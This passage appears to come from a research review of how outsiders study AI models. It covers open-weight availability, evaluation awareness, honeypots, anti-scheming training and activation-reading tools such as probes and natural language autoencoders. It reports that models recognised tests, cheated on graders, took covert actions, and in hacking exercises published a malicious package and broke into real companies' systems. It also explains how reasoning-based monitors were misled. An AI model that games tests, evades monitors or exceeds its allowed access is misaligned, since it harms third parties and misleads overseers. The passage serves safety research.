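An outsider could repeat most of this work, because the target models are public and small enough to retrain on a single chip. The work involved trying 1,601 ways of changing a model's weights, which outsiders could not have done if the developer had kept the weights private.

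### How far open models are behind

For each major open-weight release, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as well on an index kept by the testing company Artificial Analysis. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek R1 was 130 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95.

On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open model comes out, so any single figure depends partly on the date of measurement. The true gap may also be larger, because closed developers could have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

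Other measures also show open models several months behind. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, gives a range of four to eight months from external data and finds that the gap had narrowed over two years. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions but eight to ten months on those with private ones. One possible reason is that public questions get into training data, which would make open models look closer than they are.

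The trend is holding, but it depends on a small number of companies, many of them Chinese. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, found that without two American releases in October, Meta's Muse Spark Open and Reflection AI's Beam, more than 20 Chinese open-weight models would have ranked above the best Western one. Chinese companies don't always publish their best work either. In mid-November, Bloomberg reported that Alibaba had launched its new flagship, Qwen4-Max, without releasing the weights. Safety researchers often use Alibaba's smaller Qwen models, and the automated researchers used several, so outsiders will be affected mainly if Alibaba stops releasing those as well.

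Meta, long the best-known American supporter of open weights, now seems to decide model by model whether to release them. In August it released Muse Glimmer, a small model that runs on a personal computer, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay warning against leaving advanced AI in the hands of a few (ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model*, 2026). In September the company would not say whether it would release the weights of Muse Spark 1.3 (Constantin, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

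On 12 October, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) announced the company's most capable models, which it sells access to through its API. Three days later, Meta released the weights of a weaker model. *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes this model as having 816 billion parameters and a licence with limited commercial terms. Meta gave it extra safety training because its weights would be public.

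Governments may also affect the supply of open models. On 20 November, the Republican chairs of two US House committees called American companies' growing use of Chinese open models a security risk. According to the news site The Record, their report recommended barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives. Such a rule could discourage researchers whose institutions depend on federal contracts from using the models, even though it would not remove the files from the internet. By Raschka's figures, a researcher who switched from Kimi K3.1 Pro to Ergo would be using a model another 84 days behind.

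### Safeguards that depend on the gap

A developer that keeps its model's weights closed can screen requests with misuse classifiers, ban accounts and tighten its rules after an attack, because every request passes through the company. Once people have downloaded an open model, its developer can't recall it, watch how they use it or make them install an update. Users don't need their own data centre to run an open model, since outside platforms may host it, as seven did for Muse Spark Open on the day of its release. A host can add its own safeguards, but users can switch to a host that doesn't.

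Banning someone from a closed model prevents misuse only until they can get a similar ability elsewhere. If a closed model gains a dangerous skill on 1 March and open models match it three months later, the ban prevents that use until about 1 June. A longer gap between closed and open models extends this protection, but safety research would ideally have no gap.

The overall gap is a poor guide to how long the protection lasts, because the gap differs by skill. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 84.5% on a test of finding known security flaws, above Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but trailed both on a test of turning flaws into working attacks.

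Kimi K3 was further behind on the hardest work of that kind. TechInformed describes tests by British and American government agencies in which Kimi K3 never gained full control on 41 tasks involving the part of the Chrome browser that runs web programs. The strongest models in the comparison did so on 20 on average. CAISI, the American agency, still rated Kimi K3 above the open model that had been the best at hacking in June. The agencies also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

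Open models can already do real damage. According to an October report listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 used public security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users to create attacks on six releases of the browser. The attacks needed only one click from the victim.

Developers can respond by making open models safer. Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, and gave selected security partners access first. A delay gives defenders time to fix flaws but leaves the released model just as capable. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot tried to make Kimi K3.1 Pro itself less dangerous by removing cyber-related material from its training text and reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping its general coding skills.

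Moonshot compared the result with a similar version trained without the cuts, using its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores of two other open models on the same test:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with the material removed | 81.0% |
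| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Removing the material from the training data doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But Kimi K3.1 Pro still gained 47.7 points over its predecessor, compared with the 57.2 it would have gained otherwise, so the removal prevented only about a sixth of the improvement. Much of the skill needed to break into software seems to come with general software ability. Data removal should work better for subjects that overlap less with the rest of a model's work.

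Moonshot aimed to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". It judged that it had succeeded, because DeepSeek's open model already scored higher. This is a modest aim, since it allows open models to keep improving as closed models do, with the market determining the gap between them. Anyone with enough computing power could also train the model on the missing material.

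This approach restricts safety researchers much less than withholding the weights would. They can still read the filtered model's activations, train flaws into it and rerun each other's experiments. The filtering mainly hinders studies of hacking itself, such as tests of whether a monitor can spot a skilled attack.

### Do findings on open models apply to closed ones?

Nearly all language models, open and closed, share the same basic design and stages of training. Chen and colleagues found that the methods their agents discovered still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had practised on. In new searches on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, the agents reduced all ten failures together.

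They also tried the approach on a closed model. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to improve an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The agent could choose only the training data, not the method. Its best attempt used about 2,400 examples and scored 65% for alignment in automated audits, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is good evidence that automated search can help with a leading closed model, but little evidence about whether the fixes found on small open models would work there, because the agent ran a new search with a different goal and different rules.

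The fixes may not work as well on leading closed models. Chen and colleagues chose target models that were still bad at the behaviour in question, so that there was room to improve. Developers of leading closed models have usually trained out the easy failures, and the remaining ones may need different fixes. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which leading models go through.

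Companies train their models differently, which matters especially for studies of written reasoning. MiniMax trained the chain of thought of its open model M1 heavily against a reward model, a second model that scores text. Moonshot penalised length so strongly in Kimi K2 that the model reasoned for a paragraph at most. OpenAI tries to keep its graders from seeing the reasoning. If M1 rarely mentions bad intentions, MiniMax's training may be the reason, and OpenAI's models might behave quite differently.

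In Dhoot's experiment with planted hints, both open and closed models rarely hid their use of a complex hint, but OpenAI's closed GPT-5.5 hid its use of simple hints more than ten times as often as the company's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. An outsider who could study only the open model would have been right about the general pattern but would have greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.5 hid its use of simple hints.

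Open models are therefore better for testing whether a method can work than for estimating how often a closed model misbehaves. The size of the largest open models also makes them hard to study. Kimi K3.1 Pro has nearly 3 trillion parameters, about 40 times as many as the largest model in the automated researchers' experiments. Storing its weights at half a byte each takes about 1.5 terabytes, and training needs more memory on top of that. Many outside researchers will keep working on much smaller models, so in practice the gap between what they study and what people use is wider than three months.

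### Access by invitation

The main substitute for open weights is privileged access, in which a developer gives chosen outsiders more access to a closed model than customers get. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, from early 2026, drew on raw reasoning from four developers' models. Because this evidence came from the companies' own models, it didn't depend on whether results from open models carry over to closed ones.

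Customers of closed models usually see only a summary of the model's reasoning, or nothing at all. Summaries can be missing, as many of GPT-6 Astra's were in some of UK AISI's tests. Another model writes them, and it may replace odd wording or leave out a sentence that a monitor needed. Developers of open-weight models have less reason to hide the reasoning, since anyone who runs the weights can read it. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, saved the model's reasoning through Moonshot's API on launch day, before the weights were out.

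Closed developers are unlikely to start publishing raw reasoning. OpenAI has a safety reason to hide it, which is to avoid pressure to make it look good. Developers also have a competitive reason, because a rival can train a model on the outputs of a stronger one, a practice called distillation, and full reasoning would be valuable for this. ABC News reports that the Trump administration has promised to crack down on distillation by Chinese companies, while Zuckerberg defends the right to learn from anything one can observe.

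Companies also withhold some ways of running a model. *Think Fast*, for example, could not test Astra with reasoning turned off. The government agencies that tested Kimi K3 compared it with closed American models whose safeguards had been disabled. An outsider running the same tests on the public versions, with their safeguards active, could have mistaken a refusal for a lack of skill. Similarly, only people working with Anthropic could have retrained the early version of Opus 4.8.

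Access by invitation has weaknesses that better science can't fix. The company chooses whom to invite, what to show them and for how long. METR's investigators, for example, had six days at OpenAI to study the July incident. Outside researchers often can't publish the transcripts behind their conclusions, so others can't check the work. Those who hope to be invited back also have a reason to soften their criticism. These problems would matter less if many independent groups had access, but each new group adds to the company's security risks and costs.

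### If either route closes

| What an outsider wants to do | With downloaded weights | With a public product | With privileged access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read activations | Yes | No | Only if the company allows it |
| Train in a flaw, or train one out | Yes | Only within the company's rules | Only if the company allows it |
| Repeat the same experiment years later | Yes | Often not, once the model changes | Rarely |
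| Read the raw reasoning | Yes | Usually not for closed models | Often |
| Test the most capable models | No, usually months behind | Yes, once released | Yes, sometimes before release |

If companies stopped releasing weights, researchers could continue to study the models already released, but that work would become less relevant over time. They could still test new interpretability tools on small models, but nobody outside the companies could examine a new design. Redwood Research could calculate Kimi K3's serial depth after Moonshot published the model, but outsiders trying to calculate Astra's had to rely on an anonymous source and a remark from OpenAI's chief scientist.

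Without privileged access, outsiders would lose their main check on what companies report about their own models. UK AISI tested Astra before release and confirmed that it had far more control over its reasoning than the previous model. With only the public version and its incomplete summaries, AISI could not have measured this properly, and outsiders would have had to trust OpenAI's own report.

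Open weights can't make up for that loss, because the raw reasoning of Kimi K3.1 Pro is not evidence about Astra's reasoning. Privileged access could in principle replace open weights for some projects, but a company that is becoming more secretive might well cut back on both. The public would notice if Moonshot or Meta stopped publishing weights, but might never hear that a developer had shortened an evaluator's visit or handed over fewer transcripts than last time.

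## Safety tests that models can recognise

Researchers learn how a model behaves mainly by testing it. They give it a chance to misbehave and infer from what it does how it will act for customers. This inference is sound if the model can't tell the test from real use, or if it can tell but acts the same way regardless. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) calls the second property evaluation invariance. As models have become better at telling when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, testers have had to rely more on evaluation invariance, which is harder to check.

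A formula shows how far a test can mislead:

observed rate of misbehaviour = a × t + (1 − a) × u

Suppose a model recognises 90% of tests and never misbehaves in them, but misbehaves 5% of the time when it takes the situation for real. Testers will see a misbehaviour rate of 0.5%, a tenth of what customers would see. If the model recognised every test, the results would contain no information about how often it misbehaves when it takes the situation for real.

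Models can identify a test without being told. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model, while searching the web for obscure facts, recognised the benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

### The anti-scheming experiment

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, which made o3's odd vocabulary well known. The researchers tested whether training could stop a model from scheming, meaning secretly pursuing aims its developers don't share. They counted covert actions, such as breaking a rule in secret or failing a test on purpose. In one scenario, a model taking a chemistry test finds a document saying that models scoring above 50% will not be released.

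The researchers wrote a short set of rules against covert action and strategic deception, and trained o3 and o4-mini to reason about the rules before acting. They then tested the models on 26 evaluations that differed from the training and covered more than 180 environments. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

After the training, the models also wrote more often that their alignment was probably being tested, so they may have learned to spot tests rather than to be honest. To check, the researchers intervened on the models' reasoning to change whether it treated the situation as a test. Covert actions became rarer when it did and more common when it didn't. Awareness of being tested therefore caused some of the good behaviour, and the researchers could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement.

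Before any safety training, o3 also wrote more about graders and monitors as reinforcement learning went on, so anti-scheming training is not the only source of this awareness.

### Suppressing awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic tried a different check in the same month, in the automated audit it published with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote in about 13% of the audit's conversations that it seemed to be in a test. Anthropic's researchers looked for activation patterns associated with recognising a possible test, and suppressed them while the model repeated the scenarios.

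Misbehaviour became more common in some scenarios. Anthropic still judged the model better behaved than its predecessors, so its ability to recognise tests explained only part of its good results.

Unlike editing the reasoning, suppressing the activations that help a model recognise a staged conversation can work even when the model's written reasoning doesn't mention a test. But it may also change more than researchers intend, because the same activations could help the model recognise a dishonest request. The model might then misbehave because it had become easier to deceive, which would lead researchers to overestimate the effect of test awareness.

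### The models of late 2026

According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of Apollo's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's figure was 50.6%. Gemini 4 Argon also wrote that evaluators were reading its reasoning.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. OpenAI therefore distinguishes metagaming, which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model, from oversight gaming, which is acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines the intended meaning of the test result. On these measures, Astra sometimes scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol and sometimes lower.

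There is some direct evidence that recognising a test changes the behaviour of Claude Fable 5.2, released in November. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which the model often cheats and added one line at the top saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative, but a drop that large is hard to attribute to chance.

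Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) says the two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, so results for Mythos 5.2 are also relevant to Fable 5.2. According to cheema, Anthropic had an investigator with interpretability tools review the model's audit transcripts, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10 for awareness of being tested. A score of 6 or more means that internal evidence connects this awareness to a particular choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36% for three other recent Claude models.

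| Model | Setting | Where testers looked for awareness | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Automated audit | The model's own remarks | About 13% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum effort | Chain of thought | 50.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding work at OpenAI | Chain of thought | 9.6% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Automated audit | Activations, if tied to a choice | 43% |

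Each of these figures comes from a different method, so together they don't form a trend. Comparisons within a method are more useful, and in both Apollo's tests and Anthropic's audits the newest model was the most aware of being tested.

### Mistaking the real world for a test

So far, recognising a test has made models behave better than they otherwise would. It can also make them behave worse, because a model that treats everything around it as unreal may act without restraint.

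In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking exercises. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a hidden flag from a fictional target. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open.

The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5. The model decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. It spent most of the session trying to register an account, looking for phone numbers and briefly for cryptocurrency to pay for one. After it published the package, 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked login details, which the model used to enter a security company's live database.

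Throughout the incident, Mythos 5 wrote that the internet it had reached was a simulation. Anthropic tested how reasonable this was by showing each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly read the resulting evidence as coming from real systems for only 1% of its actions.

Anthropic also replayed the moment when the model settled on its plan, with stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about as often as before. It abandoned that route only when the output included a line explicitly identifying the host as live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of replays.

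In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures because the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based on what they wrote. It attributes the incidents instead to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness.

The belief that they were in a simulation doesn't explain the models' behaviour in all four incidents. An internal research model spent about 50,000 tokens working out whether the internet was real, and wrongly concluded it was a replica. But Claude Opus 4.7 knew it had found a real company, and assumed it had permission because the company was reachable and had almost the same name as the fictional target. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice forbidding access reduced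 the share of replays in which the model interacted with the company's system from about 69% to 23%, and in most of the remaining cases it only read data. The fourth model, an early version of Opus 4.6, treated the outside machines as part of the exercise after repeatedly trying to give up on a task it could no longer complete.

Mythos 5 also harmed outsiders in tests run by UK AISI, which had deliberately left internet access on. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs.

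These cases suggest that t can be higher than u in the formula above. A model might behave better than usual in a test of honesty and worse than usual in a hacking exercise, so a developer who knew only how often the model recognised tests could not tell which way to correct the results. The incidents also contributed to Anthropic raising its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low in the system card for Mythos 5.1.

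### Awareness that nobody can read

Developers often measure a model's awareness of being tested by reading its chain of thought, so a loss of readable reasoning would also hide the gaming of tests. OpenAI detects oversight gaming by having GPT-5.4 Thinking read the model's reasoning. Apollo compared Astra with GPT-5.5 rather than Sol because it had no access to Sol's reasoning.

Suppose a model recognises half of its tests and says so in 80% of those cases. Its developer will measure an awareness rate of 40%. If a later version still recognises half but says so in only 20% of those cases, the measured rate falls to 10%. The developer could easily mistake this for progress and might trust the test results more, even though they have become less reliable. Astra writes less reasoning than Sol and controls it better, so a low rate of stated awareness is weaker evidence that Astra rarely recognises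 tests than it would have been for older models. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

Readable reasoning can mislead a monitor too. Anthropic later ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, and the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's references to a simulation led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, it flagged about 50%. To catch this kind of failure, a company needs a monitor that assesses the actions separately from the reasoning.

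### What a staged temptation can prove

The argument for honeypots is that they catch models misbehaving, though the experts interviewed by UK AISI disputed their value. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI took the hardest tasks in ExploitGym and planted a second flag in the surrounding infrastructure, which a well-behaved model should leave alone. At maximum effort and without production safeguards, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted systems in 55.4% of runs. Astra never did, and it solved the assigned task honestly in 1.3% of runs.

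In this test, Astra often reasoned about being evaluated, but mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible. Sol also reasoned about how the trap was built. Astra's zero therefore doesn't seem to be simply a result of recognising the trap, though OpenAI warns that two planted services provide little evidence about other situations.

Fable 5.2 better supports the sceptics' case. On peralice's own set of honeypots, its cheating rate averaged about 10%, roughly a third of the rate for the next best model, Opus 5.5. But it cheated on an ordinary programming task that happened to have an exploitable scoring method. peralice's impression is that Fable 5.2 lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. If so, its good results on honeypots reflect how it behaves in those tests more than how honest it is in general.

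A clean test record is weaker evidence of safety the more tests the model recognises. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10% chance that a model would misbehave half the time when it believes an opportunity to do so is real. If such a model never recognised a test, its chance of passing 20 in a row would be about one in a million, so a clean record would almost eliminate the tester's suspicion. If it recognised 90% of tests and behaved well in those, it would pass each test 95% of the time and all 20 about 36% of the time. A clean record would then reduce the tester's suspicion only to about 4%. These figures assume that the model recognises each test independently of the others. If all 20 tests came from the same software and shared the same recognisable signs, the suspicion might hardly fall at all.

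Bad behaviour in a honeypot is usually stronger evidence than good behaviour, but it is harder to interpret when the model recognises the test. Anthropic built a simulated hacking exercise that could be solved only by going out of bounds. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. Whenever the newer models did harm, they had correctly said that the environment was fake. UK AISI had the same difficulty with Astra's simulated attacks on outside software projects. If Astra attacks only when it correctly judges that nothing is real, the attacks are much weaker evidence of what it would do in a real setting. But Mythos 5 was just as willing to call an environment fake when it was real.

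Honeypots are still worth running because they reveal problems that developers can investigate. They are much less useful for showing that a model is safe, and will become even less useful for this as models get better at recognising them.

### Tests built from real use

Developers can make tests harder to recognise by building them from real work. OpenAI compared Astra with Sol on simulated coding tasks in which each model wrote a new last turn for a real conversation. Another model imitated the computer systems' responses, so the tested model's actions could not cause damage.

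OpenAI then asked Sol to pick out the real record from pairs of real and simulated ones. It wrongly chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, so the simulation was fairly realistic but not perfect. Astra showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the simulated runs and Sol in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out every case in which either model's reasoning showed awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol. This is some of the best evidence that Astra really is better behaved, though OpenAI could only leave out cases where the awareness appeared in the reasoning.

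The method also gives a model little room to carry out a long plan, because the model writes only the last turn, and it covers only situations that arose with earlier models. Before the incidents, Anthropic had never tested a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope. Replaying old conversations would be unlikely to produce such an exercise.

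Monitoring after release largely avoids the problem of realism because the situations are real, but any harm is real too, and the company may take a long time to find it. Anthropic's first search for incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed some that also involved internet access. One of the four incidents happened in January 2026 and came to light only in August. A second search, of about 481 million transcripts, found no other case as serious. Monitors that block an action before it takes effect would help more. Anthropic says its new monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in these incidents, although it built them afterwards.

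Measuring a model's activations could reveal awareness that it never writes down. In the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic used a tool that describes activations in ordinary language. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model wrote in its reasoning that the environment was simulated, the tool's descriptions indicated that it was real. These descriptions sometimes contain made-up details, so Anthropic treats this as only weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not express.

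Better readings of a model's awareness that it is being tested would still not show how that awareness affects its behaviour. cheema mainly criticises the Mythos 5.2 system card for reporting how often awareness shaped a choice but giving almost no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result, or by how much. Anthropic could estimate this by suppressing the awareness and comparing the results, as it did with Sonnet 4.5. Outsiders can't do that to a closed model, but they can run the same task with and without a line announcing a test, as peralice did. This comparison gives at best a lower limit on the effect, because the model may already suspect a test without being told.

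## Reading internal activations as a replacement

A model that leaves something out of its written reasoning probably still has to represent it internally to act on it, so people who expect chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring to weaken often propose reading the model's activations instead. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that text-only methods cannot access knowledge that a model holds but does not express.

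### How a probe works

The simplest tool is a linear probe, which checks for a single property, such as whether a request is harmful:

score = sigmoid(w·h + b)

Here h is the list of activations at one layer for one token, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. To get w·h, the probe multiplies each activation by its weight and adds the results. The sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), turns the total into a number between 0 and 1.

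In a real model h has thousands of entries, but this example uses three. Suppose w = (2, −1, 0.5) and b = −1. If the first token has h = (1.5, 0.5, 2), then w·h = 3 − 0.5 + 1 = 3.5, and the score is sigmoid(2.5), or 0.92. If the second has h = (0.2, 1, 0.4), then w·h = −0.4, and the score is sigmoid(−1.4), or 0.20. With a threshold of 0.9, the probe would flag only the first token.

To train a probe, engineers run labelled texts through the model, save the activations, and adjust w and b until harmful examples score high and harmless ones score low. The model doesn't change. The probe may learn the wrong property, though. If most of the harmful examples mention passwords, it could learn to detect passwords instead of harm.

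### Google's probes for Gemini

Google DeepMind has put probes for cyberattack requests into its Gemini products, and Kramár and colleagues describe how hard it was to make them work on prompts unlike the training data. Long prompts were the hardest. The usual way to score a whole prompt is to average the probe's output, w·h + b, over its tokens and apply a sigmoid. A harmful request of ten tokens at +6 each would score 0.998 on its own. Among 990 harmless tokens at −2 each, the average would fall to −1.92 and the score to 0.13.

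Google's long test prompts ran to about a million tokens, mostly code, and the averaging probe missed nearly every attack in them. A probe that looks only at the highest-scoring tokens solves that problem, but a long harmless prompt then has many more chances to set off a false alarm. One such probe caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues selected a design that takes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

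| Error | Averaging linear probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 47.56% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
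| Overall weighted error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The overall figure counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because almost all real traffic is harmless. By that measure, the selected probe comes close to a language model and costs a tiny fraction as much to run. A variant of the probe scored slightly below Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro in Kramár and colleagues' results, although they write that it outperforms every language model they tested. The selected probe missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

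More recent probes do better. Alfano and colleagues built one for Beam that keeps a running memory of the conversation, so each score also reflects earlier messages. When they replayed a set of attacks on Beam, the estimated success rate fell from 8.27% without the probe to 0.56% with it. The attackers could not adapt to the probe, because this was a replay.

These results are good evidence that probes can catch misuse, where the text usually contains the harmful request or the harmful help, so a language model can label it. A replacement for CoT monitoring would also have to detect what the model itself is doing or planning, including things it never writes down. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, comes closer to this in *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), which reports a clear internal signal that accompanies reward hacking and probes that detect it. But reward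 hacking often leaves evidence in the code, so examples of it are easier to label than examples of a secret plan.

### Splitting activations into features

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt at a more general inventory. It approximates each activation vector as a sum:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction learned in training, and each f is a number for how strongly the corresponding feature is present. Training pushes most of the f values to zero, so only a few features describe any one token. For a token in a forged invoice, those features might be "financial document", "imitation" and "urgency".

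Each feature is named later, based on the texts in which it is active. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* notes that there can be far too many features for people to label by hand, and uses language models to write the labels. A label can also fit the texts it was based on but fail on others. Henry mentions a neuron in the older model BERT that seemed to encode one simple concept until researchers tried a different dataset.

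Google DeepMind's interpretability team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and was disappointed with the results. The team had predicted that classifiers built on the autoencoders' features would work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. The sum of the features also never quite reproduces the original activations, and the team sees no sign that this error will go away. This is a concern for safety because nobody knows what the missing part contains. The features were useful for exploration, for example in extracting a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a test model.

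Anthropic's Jacobian lens is a different tool for reading the concepts a model represents at its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a version that discards some of the noisiest data behind the original. This version more reliably shows the intermediate results a model uses in its reasoning, which can't be seen when a model stops writing down its steps. Ayonrinde and Lindsey present this as an early result, to be treated like something a colleague mentions at a lab meeting.

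### Translating activations into text

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., May 2026) introduced a tool that describes activations in ordinary English. It solves a problem that limited earlier methods such as *LatentQA*, which trains a model to answer questions about activations. That training requires a dataset that pairs activations with questions and answers, but those answers can't be fully reliable because nobody knows for certain what an activation encodes.

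A natural language autoencoder avoids the need for one by using two copies of the model:

1. The first copy, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector h and writes a description of it.
2. The second copy, the reconstructor, sees only the description and produces its own guess at the vector, ĥ.
3. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make the squared difference between h and ĥ small, while the reconstructor learns to guess better.

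Anthropic has used the tool in pre-release audits. With Claude Opus 4.6, it found cases where the model believed it was in a test but its output didn't mention this. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) accepts that other checks support these readings. For example, making a prompt more realistic moved the measure of test awareness in the expected direction. During the training of Opus 4.8, the tool found cases where the model seemed to be reasoning about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned one.

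The method's weakness is that it rewards descriptions for being useful to the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. A description can still score well if it gets the theme right but the details wrong. It can also score well by copying the text the model has just read, but an auditor would learn nothing new from that.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) offers some evidence against the copying explanation. It used twelve test models, each trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The descriptions named the word at 14% to 27% of positions in the text. The word never appeared in the text, so the verbalizer could not have copied it, though it might sometimes have guessed the word from the hints.

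*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) describes tests that are closer to an auditor's work and use the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B. In one test, the model had to infer facts about the writer of a text, such as their native language. For almost every phrasing of the question, Qwen3-8B did better when it read descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text itself, so its activations contained information it could not report directly. But Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, inferred far more from the text alone, which suggests that having a stronger model read the text can sometimes replace reading activations.

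In another test, 30 multiple-choice questions had the right answer marked with a black square, and a final question had a wrong answer marked. A judge read a description of the activations at the last square and had to decide whether the mark had caused the model's mistake. Performance stopped improving after the first fifth of training, and none of the redesigns helped much. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done in other circumstances. They cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that several methods of reading activations, including this one, were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether a change to the prompt would change the model's behaviour.

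False claims are the best-known error in descriptions of activations. Bazzani and Mossing reduced them by having a language model reward true statements and penalise false ones during training. Too much of this training made the descriptions vague and evasive, so they used it only for a short final phase, which made claims about the text substantially more accurate. The language model could not check claims about the internal reasoning of the model being described, because nothing in the text confirms or refutes them.

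The compute required is also a problem. If an agent writes 100,000 tokens and the verbalizer writes a 100-token description of each one, a model as large as the agent has to write 10 million tokens, a hundred times as many as the agent wrote. Averaging activations over blocks of 256 tokens would cut this to about 39,000 tokens. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, averaging helped to reveal long stretches of fabricated information, up to a point, but hid the secret words, which showed up mainly at one position. It might also hide a brief thought about escape.

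### Google DeepMind and Anthropic change course

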